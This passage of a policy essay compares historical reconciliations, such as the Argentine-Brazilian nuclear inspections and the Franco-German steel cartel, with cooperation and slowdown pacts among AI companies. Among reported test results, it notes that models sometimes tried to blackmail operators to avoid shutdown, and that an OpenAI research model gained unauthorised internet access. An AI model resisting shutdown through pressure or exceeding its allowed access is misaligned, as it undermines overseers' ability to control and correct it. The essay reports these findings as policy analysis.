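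Lind found that France and West Germany reconciled before West Germany had done much to atone, which also counts against a strong version of He's theory. Facing the past honestly may help reconciliation, but it can't be a requirement. The Sino-Japanese case better supports the narrower conclusion that trade and a common enemy are not enough to reconcile two countries when leaders on both sides benefit from the quarrel. American and Chinese leaders could benefit in a similar way from their disputes over chips and distillation.

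### Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil last fought each other in the 1820s, but they remained rivals. By the 1970s both had military governments and nuclear programmes that might have led to a bomb. Both had also refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries promise not to build nuclear weapons.

Argentina and Brazil settled a dispute over dams on the Paraná river in 1979. In May 1980, Brazil's military president, João Figueiredo, visited Buenos Aires, and the two governments agreed to cooperate on nuclear research and fuel, but the agreement did not provide for inspections. Argentina returned to civilian rule in 1983 and Brazil in 1985, and their new presidents then showed each other enrichment plants that both countries had built in secret. On 18 July 1991 the two governments agreed to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes, and created the Brazilian-Argentine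 Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) to verify that they did. Both congresses approved the agreement within five months (Marzo, 2025).

Inspectors from Argentina and Brazil check the nuclear plants in each other's countries. They come from the two countries' nuclear organisations but work for ABACC during an inspection. They compare each plant's records with the material there, as Euratom's inspectors did, and rely on seals and cameras between visits. They have good reason to be thorough, because their own country has the most to lose from a violation by the other, and to be fair, because their own country's plants will get the same treatment.

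Two countries that inspect only each other could agree to overlook each other's violations. Another agreement, signed in December 1991, therefore brought in the IAEA, which draws its own conclusions.

In 2024 ABACC had 100 inspectors for 76 facilities. They carried out 112 inspections and made 61 visits to check that plants matched their declared designs, according to ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025). The agency found no evidence that either country had broken the agreement.

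| 2024 | Visits | Inspector-days | Days per visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 91 | 156 | 1.7 |
| Brazil | 82 | 387 | 4.7 |

Visits in Brazil probably take longer because its enrichment plants are larger. ABACC trains its inspectors together with the IAEA's for work at these plants (ABACC, 2025). Fieldwork totalled 543 inspector-days, about a year's work for three full-time employees. That figure excludes preparation, laboratory work and the IAEA's own effort, but mutual inspection still costs little compared with an arms race.

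Brazil hides parts of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, to protect the design. Inspectors can still measure the uranium that goes in and comes out. An AI data centre could likewise let inspectors count chips and measure power without showing them its models, though this would reveal less about what the centre was doing. Brazil's planned nuclear-powered submarine would be harder to inspect, since inspectors can't visit a reactor on patrol. In World Nuclear News' *Grossi praises Brazil's contributions to nuclear development*, the head of the IAEA says ABACC's importance "will only grow" as Brazil goes ahead with the project.

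Of all the cases, Argentina and Brazil come closest to what an AI agreement would need, because the two rivals checked each other's use of a dangerous technology without an occupation or an outside protector. But inspections began eleven years after their first agreement, and only once both countries had civilian governments. Neither country thought that getting the bomb first would decide its future. They also shared a grievance against foreign suppliers who restricted nuclear exports to both of them. In AI, by contrast, the United States is the main supplier imposing restrictions, and China is its main target.

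### Kupchan's four stages

In *How Enemies Become Friends* (2010), the political scientist Charles Kupchan describes a sequence he found in many such cases. He does not treat Franco-German reconciliation as a separate case because it followed defeat and occupation, and he covers it only as part of European integration. The examples in the last column are therefore an interpretation.

| Stage | What happens | What each side comes to feel | Franco-German example |
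|---|---|---|---|
| 1. One-sided concession | A country facing several threats makes a risky offer to one rival | Hope | Schuman's offer of joint rule, 1950 |
| 2. Mutual restraint | Both sides make concessions and expect them in return | Confidence | Arms limits and the Saar settlement, 1954–56 |
| 3. Contact between societies | Trade and travel grow, and some groups start to lobby for closer ties | Trust | The Youth Office and town partnerships |
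| 4. A new story | Leaders, schools and the media describe the two peoples as belonging together | Solidarity | The joint history textbook, 2006 |

In Kupchan's cases, the stronger country usually makes the first concession. A misjudgment would hurt it less, and its rival is more likely to believe that the offer is voluntary, whereas an offer from the weaker side may look like surrender. On this view, Washington is better placed than Beijing to make the first risky move on AI. The two have mostly exchanged gestures that would do them little harm if the other cheated, so they have hardly begun the first stage.

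In the Council on Foreign Relations' excerpt from *How Enemies Become Friends*, Kupchan argues that lasting peace depends on whether governments show restraint abroad, not on whether they are democracies, and that some autocracies do show restraint. His best example is the Concert of Europe, through which Britain, France, Austria, Prussia and Russia kept the peace among themselves from 1815 to 1848, though several were autocracies. American Diplomacy's 2011 review of the book, also titled *How Enemies Become Friends*, adds that democracy can even hinder peace by encouraging populist nationalism.

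But the Concert supports a weaker claim than this. Kupchan concedes that some rivalry remained and that war between its members was never quite unthinkable, and several of them fought each other in Crimea from 1854. Its members did not reach deep reconciliation by Yinan He's stricter standard.

Kupchan's other conditions are less encouraging for the United States and China. The two he considers necessary are compatible social orders (similar ways of distributing power and running an economy) and some sense of a common culture. He counts only one peaceful change of the world's leading power, from Britain to the United States, and those two countries shared a language and much of their history. But he says people can come to see a common culture where they once saw none. This makes the cultural condition hard to test, because someone looking back at a success can nearly always find something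 the two sides had in common.

### Can other countries copy France and Germany?

Diplomats have recommended the Franco-German model to many other rivals. In *Franco-German Relations Seen from Abroad* (2021), Colin and Demesmay brought together experts from fifteen countries to ask whether it would work elsewhere. Demesmay concludes that France and Germany's experience is too unusual to reproduce but can give other countries a reference point and some useful ideas.

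The Western Balkans offer the best evidence of others copying the Franco-German model. Nicolas Moll finds that people there have often discussed the model since the wars of the 1990s but have rarely put any of it into practice. A major exception is the Regional Youth Cooperation Office, which six governments founded in 2016 with help from the Franco-German Youth Office. So the part they copied was youth exchange, which in France and Germany mostly built on trust that already existed. Tara Tepavac compares Serbia and Croatia with France and Germany and identifies differences in political leadership and in the state of the European Union that could make the model hard to transfer.

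The chapters on two unresolved conflicts are more hopeful than later events justified. Alla Paslavska examined whether the Franco-German model could help Ukraine and Russia after their war, which had begun in 2014. Russia launched a full-scale invasion in February 2022. Idriss Jebari argued that Morocco and Algeria could break their deadlock by tying their economies together, though he also noted that both governments saw the status quo as their safest option. Algeria broke off diplomatic relations in August 2021. These outcomes don't refute the model, since nobody had tried it, but they show that it gives governments no reason to start. France had a reason in 1950, because it was about to lose its controls on German steel and had to propose something.

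Polish officials borrowed many Franco-German methods after 1989, and Kornelia Kończal thinks these methods worked between Poland and Germany. But the Weimar Triangle, a forum of Poland, Germany and France that began in 1991, disappointed those who hoped it would give Poland a major say in Europe. Kończal suggests that the model may suit only pairs of countries, which would be a problem for any AI agreement that needed more than two parties.

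### The cases compared

In this table, "threat removed" means a side that had seriously threatened the other had lost the means or freedom to do so.

| Pair | Both democracies | Same alliance | Guarantor | Threat removed | Joint institution | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France and West Germany, 1950–63 | Yes | From 1955 | United States | Largely | ECSC | Deep |
| West Germany and Poland, 1970–89 | No | No | A different one for each | Partly | Textbook commission only | Shallow |
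| Germany and Poland since 1990 | Yes | From 1999 | United States | Yes | European Union, from 2004 | Close to deep |
| China and Japan since 1972 | No | No | United States, mainly for Japan | At first | No standing body | Shallow |
| Argentina and Brazil, 1980–83 | No | Only a loose regional pact | None in practice | No | No | Narrow nuclear cooperation |
| Argentina and Brazil since 1991 | Yes | Only a loose regional pact | None in practice | Largely, through inspection | ABACC | Lasting peace |
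| United States and China on AI, 2026 | No | No | None | No | No | Incident channel agreed but not visibly working |

Narrow cooperation has appeared without most of these conditions. West Germany and Poland renounced force against each other while on opposite sides of the Cold War, and Argentina and Brazil began nuclear cooperation under military governments. India and Pakistan, which are not in the table, have exchanged lists of their nuclear sites every January since 1992, despite several armed clashes, so that neither attacks them by mistake. Deep reconciliation has been much rarer, and in these cases it came only where both countries were democracies and had a joint institution, although Argentina and Brazil came close to it without a guarantor.

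The evidence supports little more than that. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, and the historical rows cover at most six of them, from four pairs of countries. The conditions also tend to occur together. American victory in 1945 brought West Germany democracy, protection and limits on its arms within ten years, and the end of the Cold War did much the same for Poland. Joint institutions may be as much a result of good relations as a cause. Argentina and Brazil had been showing each other their secret nuclear plants for several years before they set up ABACC.

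Studying only successes creates another problem. Suppose that eight out of ten reconciled pairs had a joint institution, and so did 32 out of 40 unreconciled pairs. The share is 80% in both groups, so the institution may have made no difference. Kupchan guards against this by including six failures alongside nine successes in his main case studies. One of the failures is the alliance between China and the Soviet Union, which collapsed around 1960 even though both countries were communist and had a common enemy.

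But in all six failures the countries had already formed a partnership, so these cases help explain why some partnerships last or deepen and others don't. The comparison leaves out rivals that never made a first concession, or made one and got nothing back, and the United States and China could still end up among them.

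## Cooperation between competing AI companies

French and German steelmakers agreed to cooperate long before their governments did. In September 1926, a year after French troops left the Ruhr, producers in Germany, France, Belgium, Luxembourg and the Saar formed the International Steel Cartel, which lasted in one form or another until France and Germany went to war in 1939. The cartel is the closest Franco-German precedent for an agreement between AI companies.

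### The steel cartel of 1926

France had recovered Lorraine in 1919, along with steelworks that had been selling to German customers. The Treaty of Versailles let their steel into Germany duty-free only until January 1925. After that, the French companies needed a new way into the German market, and the German companies were not eager to give them one. Europe's mills could also make more steel than they could sell. The cartel shared out production, and separate deals let a fixed amount of steel from Lorraine and Luxembourg into Germany.

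Every three months a committee estimated demand and set a total tonnage. Germany's share was about 40% and France's a little under a third. A country that exceeded its quota paid $4 a ton into a common fund, and one that fell short received $2 a ton. If the total for a quarter was 7 million tons, Germany's quota was 2.8 million. If its mills made 3.1 million, they owed $1.2 million.

German sales kept growing, so the Germans paid most of the penalties and soon threatened to leave. According to the Press' *Continental Steel Trust* (1927), they withdrew their resignations that February in return for lower payments, and promised to limit their exports to France.

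Many people hoped that such agreements would help keep the peace. Bertilorenzi's *Legitimising Cartels* describes how the League of Nations and the International Chamber of Commerce made these agreements respectable. *Les effets de la grande crise sur les relations franco-allemandes* (1995) describes the steel cartel as central to European politics as well as trade, and lists it among the agreements that the Depression damaged. The cartel's quota system had broken down by 1931. Producers formed a new cartel in 1933, and the British joined two years later.

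The new cartel controlled only exports, so it put no limit on the steel that German mills made for use at home, which increasingly meant weapons. The companies kept cooperating while Germany rearmed because they had agreed on prices and market shares, and Hitler's government decided how the steel was used.

When Acheson first heard of Schuman's plan in May 1950, he feared it was a cover for another huge cartel. Private quotas had suited the steelmakers, but their customers and workers had no say in them. The ECSC banned such agreements and had a public authority enforce the ban. This did not entirely end them. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 16 February 1994* (1994) dealt with agreements between producers of steel beams under the treaty article that contained the ban.

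### What the AI companies have built together

In July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research. Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about flaws in their models or safeguards, attacks on their systems, and model abilities that could cause serious harm. The US and Chinese governments took another eighteen months to agree on a channel for AI incidents. The Forum has published little about what its members share with each other, and no outside body checks whether a company has withheld information.

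Legal review slows down even this kind of exchange. Just Security explains that a researcher who finds a weakness in one company's model may suspect that competitors' models share it. In-house lawyers do not think the law is clear enough to let researchers simply contact their counterparts, so they have to review each case, and busy researchers may decide not to ask.

OpenAI and Anthropic went further in the summer of 2025 and tested each other's models. Each ran its own safety tests through the other's developer API, and both relaxed some of their external safeguards for the tests. Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. They published their results in August.

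Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with dangerous requests, but that o3 behaved as well as Claude or better in most tests. In contrived situations, models from both companies sometimes tried to blackmail their operators to avoid being shut down. OpenAI found that Claude followed a developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them. In tests for made-up facts, Claude refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more and got more wrong.

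Anthropic thus announced that a competitor's model did better than its own, which a company interested only in sales would have avoided. But the companies risked little. The International Center for Law & Economics notes that the exercise covered only models that were already public, so outsiders could have run many of the same tests. Each company also knew its own models and tests better than the other's, which makes the scores hard to compare. People worry most about new models that a company is still using only internally, and neither company gave the other access to those.

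Shortly before the results came out, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude, accusing it of breaking the terms of service, but said it would still allow access for safety tests. The two companies kept their safety exchange separate from their commercial dispute, much as France and West Germany signed the ECSC treaty without settling the status of the Saar.

### The calls to slow down

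In June 2026 the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, published an essay about AI systems that could design their own successors. It said that the company expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that several well-funded developers in several countries would have to stop, and each would have to be able to check on the others. Nobody could meet those conditions in 2026, so the offer required little of Anthropic and was weak evidence of its intentions.

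In July 2026, AI company employees made a joint appeal, "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that its signatories included senior executives. The signatories asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown but did not demand an immediate stop. A 2023 letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, had called for a six-month pause in training, and Felstead notes that no company paused. The 2026 letter came from people the companies need, who could take their skills elsewhere. But *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) pointed out that no company could risk slowing down alone.

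In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. Stan (2026) gives the sequence of events in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. Amodei wrote that government mediation would help and that the companies would need a narrow waiver from antitrust (competition) law to hold certain conversations. Two days later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk also supported the call. The companies have not published any agreement on what each would stop, for how long, or how the others would check.

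OpenAI did pause training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, but for a different reason. One of its research models had gained limited access to the internet. The company had already announced a two-week pause of some training in August. In November OpenAI said that its frontier training now ran without live internet access, and that a central system could halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

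These pauses are evidence that a developer can stop its most important work at short notice and later resume it, which any joint pause would require. They are weaker evidence that OpenAI would hold back for the sake of cooperation. A company that cared only about itself would also have stopped, because another escape could have brought lawsuits and new laws. A pause when a company's own models seemed to be under control would be a harder test of its willingness to cooperate.

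### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump published an accord with six companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes it as a set of voluntary commitments to safety practices. Microsoft and Amazon, both members of the Frontier Model Forum, are not among the six.

The companies promised to strengthen their internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them, and set up a board committee to consider the auditor's reports. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reported that some of them were already doing some of this. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026)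 summed up the terms: press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on the internet and society, told the Associated Press that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race would reduce the risks.

On 3 December the six companies and the administration's AI task force added deadlines. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire its auditor, and announce a plan for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the controls should stop models from getting into digital systems "in unexpected ways", as had happened at OpenAI. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by the end of January. Stan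 (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The common deadline is useful because no company has to pay for an audit while its competitors avoid one. But each company chooses its own auditor, and the reports go to its own board. Euratom's inspectors worked for a common body, so France and West Germany could each learn whether the other was complying. The accord does not promise competitors this information, so it gives Anthropic and OpenAI little more reason to trust each other.

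### Which promises bind anyone

| Step | Who has to act | What follows if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Forum's information-sharing agreement, 2025 | The members | The others may stop sharing |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's mutual tests, 2025 | Nobody, now that the tests are over | Nothing |
| Employees' letter, July 2026 | Nobody | Some signatories might resign |
| Chief executives' calls to slow down, September 2026 | Nobody | Embarrassment |
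| White House accord, September 2026 | Six companies, "morally" | Embarrassment, and perhaps a law |
| State laws in Illinois, California and New York | The developers they cover | The state can take them to court |

ML Strategies, a Washington consultancy, reports that Illinois became the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier models, while California and New York require only disclosure. The strongest requirement to accept outside audits therefore comes from state law rather than from anything the companies have agreed to.

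The accord may bind the companies slightly more than its wording suggests. American law forbids companies to deceive their customers, and investors can sue over misleading statements. A company that announced an audit and never carried it out would therefore risk legal action, a risk that governments do not face when they break similar promises to each other.

The vaguer a promise is, the less a company risks by breaking it. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another safety-conscious project, and start helping it, if that project came close to building AI that could outperform people at most valuable work. OpenAI decides for itself whether another project qualifies, so a competitor could hardly rely on the promise.

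### A government above the companies

The US government could act as guarantor between American AI companies, a role nobody can play between the United States and China. It could also fine a company for cheating, which it never did to France or Germany.

Take a company that would rather exploit its competitors than cooperate, with R = 3, T = 4, P = 2 and S = 0. Left alone, it does better by racing whatever the others do, which is the prisoner's dilemma in the Axios headline. Now suppose that a law requires restraint, and let f be the fine for racing multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If the company thinks its competitor will comply with probability p, compliance is worthwhile when

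3p ≥ p(4 − f) + (1 − p)(2 − f),

which simplifies to p ≥ 2 − f.

| Expected penalty for racing (f) | How sure the company must be that its competitor will comply |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 | No degree of certainty is enough |
| 1.5 | 50% |
| 2 or more | It complies whatever it expects |

A penalty in the middle of this range makes cooperation possible but still requires some trust between the companies. A large enough penalty makes trust unnecessary, even between companies that would otherwise cheat each other. Current penalties are small. California's law caps them at $1 million per violation, while a leading training run cost about half a billion dollars in 2025.

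According to the Center for American Progress, the US government's unprecedented use of export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in June forced the company to withdraw them from public access. But the government has mostly chosen voluntary arrangements. Trump cancelled a May signing ceremony for his order on frontier models because he disliked that version and did not want to endanger America's lead over China, according to Fortune (2026). In the version he signed in June, he asked the companies to collaborate.

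A common legal system makes it easier to write an enforceable agreement. If two American companies agree on what an auditor may see and how it must protect their secrets, either can sue over a breach. France and West Germany had to create a court by treaty to make their coal and steel agreement enforceable.

The companies also know each other's methods because staff move between them. California generally refuses to enforce contracts that forbid someone to join a competitor. Most of Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling future AI, moved to Anthropic in 2024. If a company secretly broke a pause, any employee who left might reveal it. The United States and China lack this kind of openness with each other. It doesn't necessarily produce goodwill, though. The Anthropic founders who came from OpenAI left partly because they disagreed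 with its direction, and they chose to compete with it.

### Customers, investors and new owners

Cooperation can also put a company's survival at risk. If France had misjudged West Germany over coal, its steelmakers would have lost sales, but France would have survived. A developer that pauses alone may lose customers, then investors, and then the researchers it needs to catch up. The government could reduce this risk by making every leading developer pause at once, but investors may still prefer companies in other fields.

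The accord is voluntary, so a later owner of any of the six companies could drop it. SpaceX, for example, had already absorbed xAI when xAI's founder signed. States cannot be sold, and although France changed governments several times in the 1950s, the ECSC treaty bound each new one.

A company's board may be unable to hold the company to its promises. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he was back within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave and investors pressed for his return. Although the dispute wasn't mainly about a promise to competitors, it shows how quickly staff and investors can force a board to reverse a decision. This matters for the accord, which sends the auditors' reports to company boards.

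### What antitrust law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Some agreements are illegal per se, meaning that a court condemns them without considering any justification. These include price-fixing and, ordinarily, agreements to limit output. Felstead thinks a court might also treat a joint pause as illegal per se, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or sell something.

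Safety may not be an acceptable defence against an antitrust charge. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. Felstead suggests that judges might be more lenient with AI companies, because a catastrophe would harm people who had never bought anything from them, but thinks that no company's lawyer would want to spend years in court testing this.

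The legal risk of a pause depends on how the companies design it. Under a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, a developer whose model failed a test for dangerous abilities would pause work on it and notify the others, who would pause work on similar models until someone had fixed the problem. The table lists Felstead's reading of several versions alongside other kinds of cooperation. The first two rows follow from general antitrust law.

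| What the companies do | Likely legal position |
|---|---|
| Jointly ask the government for regulation | Protected |
| Share warnings about attacks and security flaws | Usually lawful under the rule of reason |
| Test each other's unreleased models | Less certain, because they may reveal product plans |
| Each decide alone to pause | Little risk, because there is no agreement |
| Each hire the same auditor, who can trigger pauses | Defensible, but one firm's failed test would restrict another's output |
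| Agree with each other to pause | Serious risk of being illegal per se |
| Obey a law that requires a pause | Largely safe |

The features that would make a pause work, such as firm promises, checks and penalties for cheating, are also the best evidence of an illegal agreement. Suppose that, in the trust model, this legal risk lowers the expected payoff from joining a pause by g, and that the payoffs are otherwise the usual 4, 3, 2 and 0. The threshold for joining then rises from two-thirds to (2 + g)/3. If g were half a point, a company would have to be 83% sure that its competitor would cooperate, and if g were one point, it would have to be certain.

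Cooperating on safety may expose AI companies to antitrust claims. On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that they had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. According to Stan, the complaint contains no leaked documents and does not allege that the safety fears are fake. It relies on the executives' public statements, including Amodei's remark about needing a waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs want triple damages and a court order to stop the alleged conduct. Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) adds that the plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for rules.

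Lawyers and policy groups disagree about how much the law needs to change. Evan Miller, a lawyer, says the companies have more room for joint safety work than the talk of a waiver suggests (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). In February the antitrust agencies opened an inquiry into how competitors may collaborate, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked them for clear "safe harbors" covering safety and cybersecurity. Most of the specialists in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but wanted official guidance. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. Such a letter would not stop private lawsuits like the one filed in September, or suits by state attorneys general. Felstead thinks a statute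 would be the cleanest solution but is unlikely in the near term.

A statute would also do for AI companies what the ECSC did for steelmakers, by putting public rules in place of private agreements.

### Do joint rules protect the leaders?

Amodei's request for a waiver met suspicion within days. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, quotes Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chairman Andrew Ferguson as saying that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" when companies ask for an exemption and new regulations at the same time. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports a similar view from the administration. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. The EU's top antitrust enforcer argued that competition reduces the risks of AI, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief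 Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

The steel cartel is a reason to take the charge seriously, since its members also had respectable arguments for producing less. But whether a safety rule protects the leading companies depends partly on which companies it covers. A $5 million audit is trivial for a company with $50 billion in sales but takes a tenth of the revenue of a company with $50 million. If the rule covers only companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training, the cost of the audit will keep hardly anyone out of the market.

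A pause in AI development that covers every serious competitor preserves the leaders' advantage, while one that covers only the top few companies lets the rest catch up. The leaders would therefore prefer the broader pause for selfish reasons, but it is also better for safety, because a pause achieves little if less careful developers continue. Since self-interest and safety both favor the broader pause, the leaders' motives can't show whether it is justified. Rather than relying on those motives, it would be safer to let someone other than the leaders decide when a pause starts and ends, and to make it lapse unless new evidence justifies it.

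Ferguson, the antitrust enforcer who distrusts the companies' motives, can influence this because he is also a vice chair of the task force that oversees the accord. He attended the 3 December meeting where the companies set their deadlines. His presence doesn't give them antitrust immunity, but it makes it harder for them to use a safety meeting to form a cartel, and it lets them ask him what he would accept.

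### How far this reaches Chinese developers

These arrangements hardly apply to Chinese companies. None belonged to the Frontier Model Forum when its members signed the information-sharing agreement, and none signed the White House accord. The state laws could cover a Chinese developer that offers its models in California or New York, but an auditor from Illinois would probably not be allowed into the developer's offices in China.

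Chinese developers have also made safety commitments. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was among the 16 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, together with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a domestic set of commitments through an industry alliance. Both sets of commitments are voluntary. They give American and Chinese companies some shared terms for discussing testing, but no way to check whether the others carry it out.

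American and Chinese companies would find it difficult to repeat the 2025 mutual tests with each other. American companies can already download most Chinese models, but since September 2025 Anthropic has refused to serve companies that are mostly Chinese-owned, and the dispute over distillation gives it another reason to refuse. A neutral data centre like the one Harack and colleagues propose could run the tests for both sides.

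Chinese companies also make a purely American pause harder to hold, because only the best American companies are ahead of them. When Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026, at most two of the six companies in the accord had a higher-ranked model. The others would have been pausing while already behind, so they would have had the strongest reason to refuse or cheat. An American law could force them to pause anyway, but Washington would need Beijing to impose a similar rule on Moonshot. The companies' agreement would then depend on the governments trusting each other.
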